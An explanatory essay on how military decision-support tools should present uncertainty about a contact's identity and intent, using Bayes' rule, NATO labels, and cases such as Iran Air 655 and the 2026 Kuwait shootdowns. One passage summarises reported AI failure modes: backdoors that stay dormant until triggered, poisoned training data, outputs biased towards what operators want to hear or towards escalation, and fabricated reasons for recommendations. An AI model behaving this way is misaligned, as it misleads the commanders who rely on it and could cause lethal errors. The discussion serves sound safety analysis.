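# How Decision-Support Tools Should Represent Uncertainty About an Adversary's Identity and Intentions in a Crisis

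## What crisis warning tools do and where their uncertainty arises

A decision-support tool is software that reports, interprets or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use these tools to watch for dangers such as an aircraft closing on a ship, a missile launch, an intrusion into a computer network or a column of troops near a border. Each of these is a contact, meaning something that sensors have detected but nobody has yet explained. In a crisis, two states are close to fighting but neither has committed itself. Users often know that a contact exists well before they know who sent it or what the sender wants, and they may have to act before they find out.

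Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish decision support from automated self-defence, in which a machine works out a response and carries it out by itself. With decision support, a person makes the final decision, so much depends on how that person interprets the screen.

Leaders have wanted such help since ancient times. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, recounts the story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own empire. The prophecy was accurate but did not specify which empire would fall.

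### One contact, four steps

In a hypothetical case, a warship is passing through a crowded strait at dusk when its radar shows an aircraft forty kilometres away, flying low and approaching.

The crew's first task is detection, which means deciding whether anything is there at all. Waves and birds return radar echoes, as aircraft do, and an enemy with the right equipment can create false ones. Designers therefore choose how strong a signal must be before the software raises an alert. Lowering this threshold reduces misses (real events that set off no alert) but increases false alarms (alerts with no real event behind them). Only better sensors, or more of them, can reduce both. Engineers can at least measure these errors, because they can fly a known aircraft past a radar as often as they like.

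The next step is to identify what the contact is and whom it is acting for. The ship sends a coded radio query, which a transponder on a friendly military aircraft answers. Silence is ambiguous because neither a hostile aircraft nor a friendly one with a broken transponder will answer. Software that identifies objects from images has other weaknesses. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston but might not find them in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Military Times repeats Pentagon figures from 2024 or earlier showing that Maven, the American military's main AI targeting system, recognised objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old for this field, and current models may do better.

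Outdated records can also cause a target to be misidentified. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. According to the same Military Times article, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The mistake was about what the building was, not whether a building was there.

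Even if the ship's crew correctly concludes that the aircraft is a fighter from the rival state's air force, they still have to infer intent, meaning what the people behind the contact plan to do. The pilot may be about to attack, taking photographs, testing how quickly the ship reacts, or lost. He may also have orders to fire only if the ship crosses a certain line. The aircraft could fly the same path in all of these cases.

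Probasco and colleagues distinguish sharply between predicting physical events and predicting human decisions. Software can forecast where a ballistic missile will land because the missile follows well-understood physical laws. Weather follows physical laws too, but forecasters can predict it reliably only about a week ahead. Human decisions follow no such laws, and observers can only infer them from words and actions. There are also few past examples to learn from (at most hundreds for events such as uprisings), and adversaries try to hide what they are doing. More data would ease some of these difficulties.

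The last kind of uncertainty would remain. Probasco and colleagues call it irreducible uncertainty and explain it with a coin. If you toss a fair coin often enough, you can become almost sure that the chance of heads is one half, but you still know no more about the next toss. Uncertainty about what an enemy will do is partly of this kind. If the rival commander has not yet decided, no sensor can detect his decision.

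In the fourth step, the software recommends a response, such as turning the ship away, sending a radio warning or firing. This adds uncertainty about whether the response will work, what harm it will do if the earlier estimates were wrong, and how the other side will interpret it. A recommendation can also change while the estimate of the contact stays the same. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a scenario in which a target prepares to move and an analyst asks for new strike options using only the forces already nearby. The tool then proposes a weapon with a larger blast radius, even though nobody has learned anything new about who the target is.

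Confirming that a radar contact is real does little to establish whether it will attack. Suppose a ship's radar detects a contact that has a 0.99 probability of being real. If it is real, the probability that it is a rival fighter is 0.8, and if it is a rival fighter, the probability that the pilot means to attack is 0.1. Leaving aside attacks by other kinds of aircraft, the probability of an attack is 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.079. Even if the contact were certain to be real, the probability of an attack would rise only to 0.080. A warning that reads "99% certain" would be correct about whether the contact is real but would barely help the captain judge whether an attack is coming.

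The tool can add errors that don't come from the sensors. Rosen and Anderson-Samways sort the technical failures of the most advanced AI into two groups. In the first, an adversary tampers with the system. The adversary may corrupt the training data so that the model learns subtly wrong behaviour, or feed it false inputs during operations, such as spoofed sensor readings. The adversary may also plant a hidden behaviour, such as a tendency to target allied forces, that stays dormant through testing and appears only in response to a particular trigger.

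The other family is misalignment, in which the system's behaviour departs from what its operators want without enemy interference. Training may reward a slightly wrong objective, so that the tool ranks easily confirmed targets above important ones. A model trained on a sound objective may still perform poorly in new conditions, as when one rewarded for following existing doctrine faces an opponent with irregular tactics. The output may lean towards what the operator hopes to read, such as a low estimate of civilian harm. The tool may also systematically favour escalation because it gives too little weight to political consequences relative to tactical gains.

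These failures affect different steps in the chain. Spoofed readings damage detection and identification. Training that fits only familiar opponents does much of its harm at the third step, and a bias towards escalation does its harm at the fourth. The memo claims only that experiments have produced these failures in frontier models and that they could plausibly occur in military use. It describes no confirmed case from operations, but a commander still has to allow for them. Another CSET report describes the resulting dilemma, in which leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about an adversary's intentions, but by relying on it they become uncertain about whether the AI will fail, and how badly.

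### Four kinds of tool

Identification systems on ships and in air defence have the least time to work. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile defence, track objects by radar and help crews judge which are friendly and which are threats. They deal mainly with the first two steps, though labelling an object "hostile" already involves part of the third. Probasco and colleagues list both systems among the documented cases in which people have deferred to a machine's advice.

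Missile early warning begins with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines. Ground radars then track the missile, and software calculates where it will land. Computers are good at this kind of physical prediction, but a trajectory does not show whether a government ordered the launch or what it hopes to achieve. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a policy collection prepared by Erskine, Benjamin Zala of Monash University would therefore limit what commanders use AI-assisted warning data for, giving priority to tasks such as working out evasive manoeuvres.

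Statistical conflict forecasting works over a longer span, often without any contact. Models use patterns in past events, news or social media to estimate the chance of an attack, an uprising or a war. Erskine and Miller report that the consultancy Rhombus Power has tested tools for anticipating acts of aggression, as have Silicon Valley contractors working with American special forces. Probasco and colleagues are sceptical of forecasts of violent uprisings based on social media sentiment, because the people who post may not resemble the wider population and may not act as their posts suggest.

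The newest tools are assistants built into intelligence and planning software. They run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Analysts use them to summarise reports, question documents and draft courses of action. In November 2024, Anthropic agreed to supply its model Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir. An assistant can cover all four steps in one fluent paragraph, where a sentence about what the radar picked up looks just like a sentence about what the enemy wants. Probasco and colleagues add that language models sometimes fabricate reasons for their recommendations, and that research has found people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation when it comes with such reasons.

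### How far they are in use in late 2026

Much of the public evidence comes from the United States. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. One of its seven main projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for "battle management and decision support". Another, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models. Hegseth wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He asks for measures of deployment speed, usage, mission impact and model objectivity. The memo does not require anyone to check whether a model's stated confidence matches its record, and a 30-day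 cycle would leave little time to do that for each new model.

Palantir's Maven Smart System is already in wide use and draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that yellow boxes on its display mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, while another function proposes a weapon for each target. According to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told commanders in a March letter that Maven would become a program of record by the end of September, a status that brings stable long-term funding.

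Pentagon officials told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by 22 September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). They also credited it with helping American forces to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. These figures measure speed and volume, but not how often a target was what the operators thought it was. The strikes in Iran also took place in open war, when leaders had already decided who the enemy was, so even a good record there would be weak evidence about how Maven would perform in a crisis, when that is still in doubt.

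Maven has continued to spread since September. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, can obtain Maven accounts from 1 October. Before then, only certain units had access, and only over a secret-level network. In November the Coast Guard included Maven in its plans, along with Coastal Sentinel, a network that is meant to combine its existing sensors into one shared map. Development starts at San Diego in fiscal year 2027. *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the service's promise that Coastal Sentinel "spots threats instantly". A sensor can spot a boat, but calling the boat a threat is a claim about the people on board, which belongs to the third step.

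Other states have comparable programmes, though there is less public evidence about them. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025. Probasco and colleagues report that Russian forces rely on algorithms to assess forces and determine courses of action, and that China's army has invited proposals for software to help battalion and company commanders make decisions. The French firm Thales sells a planning tool called ANTICIPE. Calls for proposals and sales brochures are evidence of interest, but much weaker evidence of use. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews reported cases of wartime use from Ukraine and from Israel's war with Hamas.

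Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that only advises. The omission rests on the assumption that a person who makes the final decision still exercises independent judgement. They think this assumption is flawed because the tool has already shaped the choices before the person sees them.

### Probability, false alarms and Bayes' rule

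How much should an alert change anyone's mind? The standard answer is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability is the stated chance that a claim is true, and odds express the same thing as a ratio: a probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence arrives. For recurring events, they come from the base rate, which is how often such an event happens. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the odds after the evidence is taken into account.

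Suppose, for example, that a household with a kitchen smoke alarm has one real kitchen fire in about 25 years, or one evening with a fire for every 9,000 without. The alarm sounds in 90% of fires and on 1% of evenings without one, usually because of toast. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, which is 90. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,000 by 90 gives posterior odds of 1 to 100, so when the alarm sounds there is about a 1% chance of a real fire. Counting alarms gives the same result, since in 25 years the family will hear about 90 false alarms and probably one for the real fire.

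If someone knows that the alarm catches 90% of fires and concludes from hearing it that the house is probably burning, they have confused the chance of an alarm given a fire with the chance of a fire given an alarm. The alarm is still worth having, because hearing it multiplies the odds of a fire by 90 and checking the kitchen takes almost no effort.

An officer on a warship may not be able to check a warning in person, and the warning can be misread in several ways. A figure of "90%" beside a radar contact might be the share of real aircraft that the radar detects. It might instead be the probability that this contact is real, that it is a rival's fighter, or that its pilot means to attack, or it might be a score for the response that the software proposes. An officer with a minute to decide could mistake any one of these for another. Before choosing any number or colour for the screen,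 the designer therefore needs to decide which separate statements a warning must contain to avoid misleading its reader.

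## Identity: who or what has been detected

A contact's identity includes what type of object it is, whose it is, and who ordered what it is doing now. A single label on a screen often does not separate these.

Identifying an aircraft's type may not establish who owns it or who ordered its flight. In 1988 both the US Navy and Iran flew the F-14 fighter, so an officer who correctly recognised an F-14 over the Persian Gulf still did not know whose it was. Even knowing the owner may not establish who gave the orders. In September 1976 a Soviet MiG-25 fighter entered Japanese airspace and landed at Hakodate. Nobody in Moscow had sent it; its pilot, Viktor Belenko, was defecting. The label "Soviet fighter" would have been accurate, but anyone who inferred from it that the Soviet government was sending a fighter against Japan would have been wrong.

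The evidence also gets weaker from type to ownership to orders. Radar returns, heat and speed reveal a good deal about type. Establishing ownership usually takes something extra, such as a transponder code, a flight plan or a known point of departure. Sensors can detect hardly any trace of orders, and a government may lie about them afterwards.

### The NATO identities

NATO forces assign each track one of seven standard identities. A track is a series of detections that the system treats as one moving object. The definitions below come from NATO's *Military Symbols for Land Based Systems* (1998). NATO has since revised that manual several times, but the labels remain in use.

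| Identity | Definition, abridged | What the label reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Identification is still to be determined | How far the work has got |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track but not identified it | How far the work has got |
| Assumed friend | Taken for a friend because of its characteristics, behaviour or origin | An inference about ownership |
| Friend | Belongs to a declared friendly nation | Ownership |
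| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | Allegiance and conduct |
| Suspect | Potentially hostile because of its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality | A judgement about threat |
| Hostile | Positively identified as enemy | Ownership, and later threat |

An operator who labels an object "pending" or "unknown" makes no claim about it. "Friend" and "assumed friend" are claims about who owns the object, which a code or a flight plan can support. An operator who chooses "suspect" is interpreting what the evidence might mean for the ship.

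The meaning of "hostile" has changed. The 1998 manual defines it by whether something belongs to the enemy, whereas a 2003 entry in NATO's glossary, *AAP 06 2019 EF* (2019), defines it by threat to friendly forces. An enemy transport plane flying home would be hostile under the older wording but perhaps not under the newer one. A neutral country's airliner that hijackers were steering at a warship would be hostile under the newer wording but perhaps not under the older one. The glossary adds that the label "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage", so an officer may call a track hostile and still have no permission to fire at it.

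The labels also require stronger evidence to assume a contact is friendly than to suspect it is hostile. Sõnaveeb, an Estonian term base whose English entry follows the style of the NATO glossary, defines an assumed friend as "a probable friend", while a suspect need only be "potentially" hostile. Neither term is assigned a numerical probability. An aircraft with a one in six chance of being hostile could reasonably be labelled unknown, because nobody has identified it, or suspect, because it might attack. Two careful officers could therefore choose different labels from the same evidence and give their superiors different assessments.

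The colour rules in the American symbol standard, *MIL-STD-2525C*, make this worse for civilian tracks that come under suspicion. Designers may fill civilian symbols with purple to distinguish them from military ones, but suspect and hostile tracks must stay red. An airliner therefore loses its purple as soon as someone becomes suspicious of it, which is when the crew would most need the reminder, although the icon inside the frame can still show a civil aircraft. NATO's list does include a label that preserves the contrary evidence, "zombie", for a suspect aircraft that conforms to air traffic rules or follows a recognised traffic pattern.

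### What silence is worth

A warship sends an approaching aircraft a coded radio query as part of a system called identification, friend or foe (IFF). Despite its name, the system can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. A friendly aircraft may fail to reply because of a broken transponder, a wrong code or a badly angled antenna.

Suppose that over a certain stretch of sea 90% of aircraft are civilian, 8% are friendly military and 2% are hostile. The ship queries each one in both the military and the civil modes. No reply comes back from 10% of the civilians, 5% of the friends and 98% of the hostile aircraft. All these figures are invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 aircraft, the silent ones are then

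- 90 civilians (10% of 900),
- 4 friends (5% of 80),
- 19.6 hostile aircraft (98% of 20).

That makes 113.6 silent aircraft, of which about 79% are civilian, 17% hostile and 4% friendly. An officer who concludes that a silent aircraft is almost certainly hostile, because hostile aircraft almost never reply, is making the same mistake as in the smoke-alarm example.

The silence raised the chance of a hostile aircraft from 2% to 17%, which is reason enough to look harder. The chance would barely have risen if the ship had sent only the military query, which civil aircraft are not equipped to answer. All 900 civilian aircraft would then have been silent, along with 4 friendly and 19.6 hostile aircraft, making the hostile share 2.1%. A screen that reads "no IFF reply" without naming the query omits information needed to interpret the silence.

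The starting figures matter just as much. If fighting has broken out and 20% of the aircraft in the area are hostile, 72% civilian and 8% friendly, then 72% of the aircraft that are silent in both modes will be hostile. A crew that expects an attack can therefore reasonably treat silence as a sign that an aircraft is hostile. But the 20% must be a share of all aircraft in the area, including airliners, and a crew under fire can easily raise its estimate of attackers while forgetting that scheduled civilian flights are still operating.

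### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American inquiry, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988). His report carries endorsements from General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three agreed that the captain, Will Rogers, had acted reasonably given what he had been told, but Crist and Crowe differed over which errors had mattered.

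The crew had grounds for alarm before the Airbus appeared. Bandar Abbas was a joint military and civil airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14s there. Another American ship had warned off an F-14 the day before. There were also intelligence reports of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend. The Airbus left 27 minutes behind any scheduled airline departure and headed straight for the ship, and nobody aboard it answered radio warnings on the military and international distress frequencies. The crew first designated it "unidentified assumed hostile". That label combines an unknown identity with a judgement about threat, and the judgement about threat determines how the crew responds.

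Then an operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14. He had queried it on a separate console and received a reply in Mode II, which military aircraft use, with a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The console accepted replies only from a range of distances that the operator set by hand. He had set it to the Bandar Abbas area, and it stayed there as the airliner flew out. Radio signals could travel unusually far in that day's weather, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield. The ship received the Mode II reply only once, in the first minutes of the flight. The main Aegis radar system held only a Mode III reply, a kind that civil aircraft give.

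The evidence for a fighter may have been genuine but about a different aircraft. Once somebody had entered "F-14" into the system, there was no place to record that doubt. Crist called the entry a "positive, authoritative identification". One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre disputed the F-14 label.

The clearest discrepancy between the reports and the record was in altitude. The captain received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The petty officer who passed on tactical information then began calling out that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing steadily. According to Crist, he reported that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet a mile and gaining speed, and by the end he was yelling. Three colleagues supported him, although Crowe doubted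 that they had all reached the conclusion independently. The officer who advised the captain on air threats relayed the reports as fact without looking at the console in front of him. When Rogers fired, at a range of nine miles, the Airbus was above 13,000 feet and still climbing.

The navy's psychiatrist and physiologist offered "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation: a person who is sure that an attack has begun may reject readings that do not fit. The equipment did little to prevent this. Operators could attach a typed label of up to 24 characters to any track on the large screens that the captain watched, but those screens could not show real-time altitude, which contradicted the crew's conclusion about the aircraft. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. He wanted the designers to show "ascending"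 or "descending" on the main display. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

Crowe thought the misidentification mattered very little, because without the F-14 label the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He also thought it unlikely that the altitude reports had settled the issue. Crist was less sure, and wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-threat adviser, but Crowe recommended against it and Carlucci had it withdrawn.

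Crist's argument is stronger. Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles, against his adviser's request, because the ship had detected no electronic emissions to support identifying the aircraft as a fighter. He might have waited again if someone had told him that it was climbing. Crowe had also misdescribed the event he was judging. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his first public account with the findings. He had said that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor, when it was actually climbing inside the corridor at between 400 and 475.

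A civil transponder reply is useful evidence even though attackers can fake one. Crowe wrote, correctly, that an attacker could give a Mode III reply or none at all to hide who he was, and that Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships that April had given none all day. Other officers could make the same argument today. But if 20% of aircraft are hostile, as in the wartime figures above, and half of all attackers imitate civil traffic, a civil reply still lowers the chance that an aircraft is hostile from 20% to about 12%. The reply would carry no information only if attackers gave civil replies as often as airliners do.

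### Flight 752 and the Kuwait shootdowns

On 8 January 2020 an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier, and its air-defence crews were expecting retaliation. Iranian investigators later reported that the crew of the mobile launcher had moved it and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner, which was climbing away from the airport, therefore appeared to be approaching the city from another direction, and the operator mistook it for a cruise missile. The investigators said he could not reach his commanders and fired without the permission his orders required.

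That account comes from the state that fired, and Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, criticised it as incomplete. Canada's own forensic team found no evidence of a premeditated attack. If the Iranian version is right, the error entered earlier than it did on the Vincennes in 1988, when people misreported accurate altitude data. On that account, the launcher's display in 2020 was wrong about direction, so an operator who read it correctly would still have been misled. A percentage calculated from those bearings would not have helped unless it allowed for the chance of misalignment. It would have been more useful for the tool to show that nobody had checked the launcher's heading since the move.

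The case also shows why the question about orders needs a separate answer. Foreign governments could say with confidence that an Iranian missile had hit the aircraft, but this did not establish that the Iranian state had decided to attack an airliner. On the available evidence, it had not.

On 2 March 2026 local time, early in the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait, a US ally. All six crew members ejected and survived. Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the fighters down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says* (2026). Many readers took "air defenses" to mean missiles fired from the ground.

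Press reports soon became more specific. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), sources familiar with the first incident reports told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the American jets. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, adds that later reporting no longer treated ground-based missiles as the main explanation, and that the early official statements had never specified whether the weapons came from the ground or the air. Those statements are compatible with the press account because a fighter on patrol is part of a country's air defences. But Central Command has declined to confirm the pilot's role, and the claim rests on anonymous sources.

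No official cause has yet been given, and Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote on 24 September that the public information had not fully explained why the Kuwaitis misidentified the aircraft. Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es' transponders were working, whether the Kuwaitis queried them, or what the pilot saw. The most suggestive detail is third-hand. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian report of the Journal's story, says that Kuwaiti forces, on high alert, declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar. An Iranian drone had recently killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port. If the detail is right, the Kuwaitis labelled the jets hostile at the start of identification, when that label should come at the end.

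It would also explain how one mistake led to the loss of three aircraft. Once the pilot believed that the formation was Iranian, all three missile launches followed from that belief, without a separate judgement for each.

In all three cases the defenders had good reason to expect an attack, but something innocent appeared first. The Vincennes crew got the nationality right but the type wrong. The Tehran operator, on Iran's account, got both wrong, mistaking a foreign airliner leaving his own capital for an incoming missile. In Kuwait the fatal error was about who owned the target, whatever the pilot thought it was. A tool that showed only "hostile" would have displayed the same word each time, and an officer who wanted to challenge it would not have known which part of the identification to check.

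### False flags and cyber attacks

Investigators of a computer network intrusion have no radar profile to examine, so they work from technical traces: the addresses of the machines that sent the commands, the internet domains the attackers registered, fragments of code that match earlier attacks, and the language settings and working hours of whoever wrote the software. The attackers can choose what these traces show, just as an aircraft's crew can choose which transponder code to send.

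The malware Olympic Destroyer is the standard example of conflicting evidence about an attacker's identity. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, it disrupted the organisers' wireless network and website and left some spectators unable to print their tickets. Security companies soon found that its code resembled code associated with North Korea, China and Russia.

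Microsoft's programming tools leave a small block of data, called the Rich header, in the programs they produce, which records the tools used. The header in Olympic Destroyer matched one from the malware of Lazarus, a group that the US government ties to North Korea, and this seemed an especially strong clue. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then noticed that the program contained code from a newer generation of tools than its header listed, which showed that somebody had copied the header from the older malware. In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of operations that included this one, but no court has tested the charges.

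Likelihood ratios show what the forger gained. Suppose a matching header would appear in half of the attacks that Lazarus carried out and, by chance, in 1% of everyone else's. Finding it then multiplies the odds on Lazarus by 50. If other attackers learn to copy the header and do so in a quarter of their attacks, finding it multiplies the odds by only 2. The evidence is weaker because the header now appears more often in other groups' attacks, even though the header and the accuracy of the match are unchanged. A tool that reports "99% code similarity" gives no information about how often other groups' attacks contain the header.

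Forged clues are a particular problem for software that compares code. Such software is trained on past attacks, most of which were not disguised, so it will tend to give the most weight to the features a careful forger would copy. Publishing a successful method of attribution also shows forgers what to imitate. Clues that are hard to fake remain more reliable, such as a group's long history of using the same infrastructure against targets that only one government cares about. Even these clues are stronger evidence about the group than about a government.

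Once the machine that sent the malicious commands has been identified, the sponsor still has to be found. The machine may be in a third country and belong to someone who doesn't know that anyone else is using it. The people operating it may be soldiers, contractors, criminals or enthusiasts. Behind them there may be a government that ordered the attack, paid for it, knew and ignored it, or knew nothing. The government's role affects whether it is legally responsible. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a private group's conduct counts as a state's own if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, but sympathy alone is not enough.

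The NATO glossary defines a covert operation as one that conceals the identity of the executor or permits "plausible deniability". An operation can permit deniability without concealing identity. Investigators may know exactly who typed the commands in a cyberattack, for example, while the government behind it can still deny having ordered it.

A tool should therefore give a probability for each link in the attribution. If there is a 95% chance that the attackers used a particular server, an 80% chance that a known group ran that server, and a 50% chance that a government ordered the group to act, the chance that all three claims are true is 38%. A headline of "95% attribution to State X" would apply the figure for the server to the government, and could start a war over a claim that is more likely false than true.

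### Is "unknown" any use to a commander?

A warship captain cannot wait months for an answer, as a cyber investigator can, because waiting for certainty about a missile means waiting until it hits. The usual complaint about labels that admit uncertainty is that "unknown" leaves the problem to the person with the least time to solve it. Crowe made this case well. Rogers had learned of the threat about four minutes before he fired, and the real decision fell within the last minute. Commanding officers, Crowe wrote, "have to go with the weight of evidence".

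The complaint is fair when a tool shows only "unknown". That label would cover both an aircraft with a 2% chance of being hostile and one with a 72% chance, and no commander should treat those alike. The complaint is also fair when an object's speed and flight path leave little doubt about what it is. An object skimming the waves towards a ship at close to the speed of sound is almost certainly a missile, and its owner can be identified later.

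It is a much weaker argument for replacing "unknown" with "hostile", because a commander can act without being certain of a contact's identity. He can turn the ship, send another warning, prepare to fire or, if the danger is great enough, fire at something he has not identified. To choose, he needs an idea of what the contact could be and how likely each possibility is. A confident label removes that information, and operators under pressure are inclined to rely on whatever identification they are given.

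A useful "unknown" label would also direct the operator to the quickest check. For Iran Air 655, the display might have read "type not established; steady civil transponder reply; one military reply, source doubtful; climbing". This takes a few seconds to read, and all of the information was available on the ship. Crist noted that a quick look at the console would have shown the adviser that the aircraft was climbing. The crew had time for this check, which mattered most, but nothing on the large screen directed them to it. A tool may also need to decline to classify a contact that resembles nothing it was built to recognise, in which case it should at least report the contact's speed, height and heading.

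Rogers's caution at 20 miles is the best evidence that commanders can work with an unresolved identity. He had heard "F-14", noticed that something was missing, and waited. The best counterevidence is the attack on the frigate USS Stark the year before, in May 1987. The Stark tracked an Iraqi military aircraft approaching across the Gulf, at a time when Iraq was not an enemy of the United States. The aircraft fired two missiles into the ship and killed 37 sailors. In response, the navy revised its rules to stress that captains need not wait to be shot at, and Rogers was operating under those rules. But the Stark's crew knew the aircraft was Iraqi and misjudged what its pilot was about to do, so a better identification would not have saved the ship.

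## Intent: what the actor means to do

The crew of the Stark correctly identified the aircraft but misjudged its pilot's intent. Intent is what the people behind a contact mean to do. It is separate from identity, from capability (what their forces are able to do) and from a hostile act (force they have already used). An allied destroyer moored alongside a warship is capable of sinking it, but the warship's crew doesn't expect it to attack.

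A hostile act does not by itself establish what the actor intends. In June 2025, after American strikes on its nuclear sites, Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar. It gave warning beforehand, and the attack killed nobody. The attack was hostile by any definition, yet Iran seems to have meant it to end the exchange without a wider war. Software that inferred Iran's plan from the launch alone would have misjudged what Iran wanted.

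### Hostile act and hostile intent in American rules

For American forces, "hostile intent" is also a legal term. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005) govern when commanders may use force in self-defence. Parts of the document are secret, but *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a manual for military lawyers, gives the main definitions and lists the 2005 rules as current that year.

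A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. Force that directly obstructs the mission of American forces also counts. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against the same targets, or the threat of force to obstruct the mission. A commander who finds either may use all necessary means to respond. He should try to de-escalate if time and circumstances permit, but the rules do not require it.

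Under a separate rule, once a senior authority has declared a force hostile, American units may attack its members because of their identity, without seeing them do anything threatening. In every other case, the commander has to judge conduct.

Much therefore depends on the word "imminent", which under the rules "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Personnel at any level may decide that a use of force is imminent, based on all the facts they know at the time. A fighter that locks its targeting radar onto a ship may be seconds from firing. A missile crew fuelling a rocket may be an hour away, and a submarine that has sailed with orders to attack may be days away. One officer could reasonably call all three attacks imminent, and another only the fighter's. The definition also sets no minimum probability, so two officers who agree on the timing can still disagree about whether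 a one-in-ten chance of attack is enough.

Gaston (2017) found that most European countries base a soldier's right of self-defence on domestic law and read it narrowly, which can leave their troops unable to respond to ambiguous threats. A British soldier told her that this meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". If a coalition shared a tool that labelled a contact "hostile intent", an American soldier might take the label as permission to fire, while a German soldier would have no such permission. A tool should therefore report what the contact is doing and what its commander may be planning, and leave the legal finding to the officer responsible for it.

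### Why intent is not a sensor reading

A radar measures something that exists when the pulse reaches it. The argument that software cannot report intent in the same way has four premises.

The actor may not have decided what it means to do. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China’s Intentions* argues that outsiders cannot know what end state the Chinese Communist Party wants, "or even whether senior party officials themselves know". The party has probably not set precise goals for dates beyond the current five-year plan, in which case spying could not reveal any.

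The actor's plan may also be conditional. Suppose a general's orders make an invasion much more likely if the government across the border falls. Analysts put the chance that it falls at 20%, and the chance of an invasion at 70% if it falls and 5% if it survives. The overall probability of an invasion is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 18%. That figure is correct, but it will be badly out of date as soon as the government falls or recovers, even though the general's orders have not changed. A commander who sees only "18%" also cannot tell that he should watch the neighbouring government as well as the general's forces.

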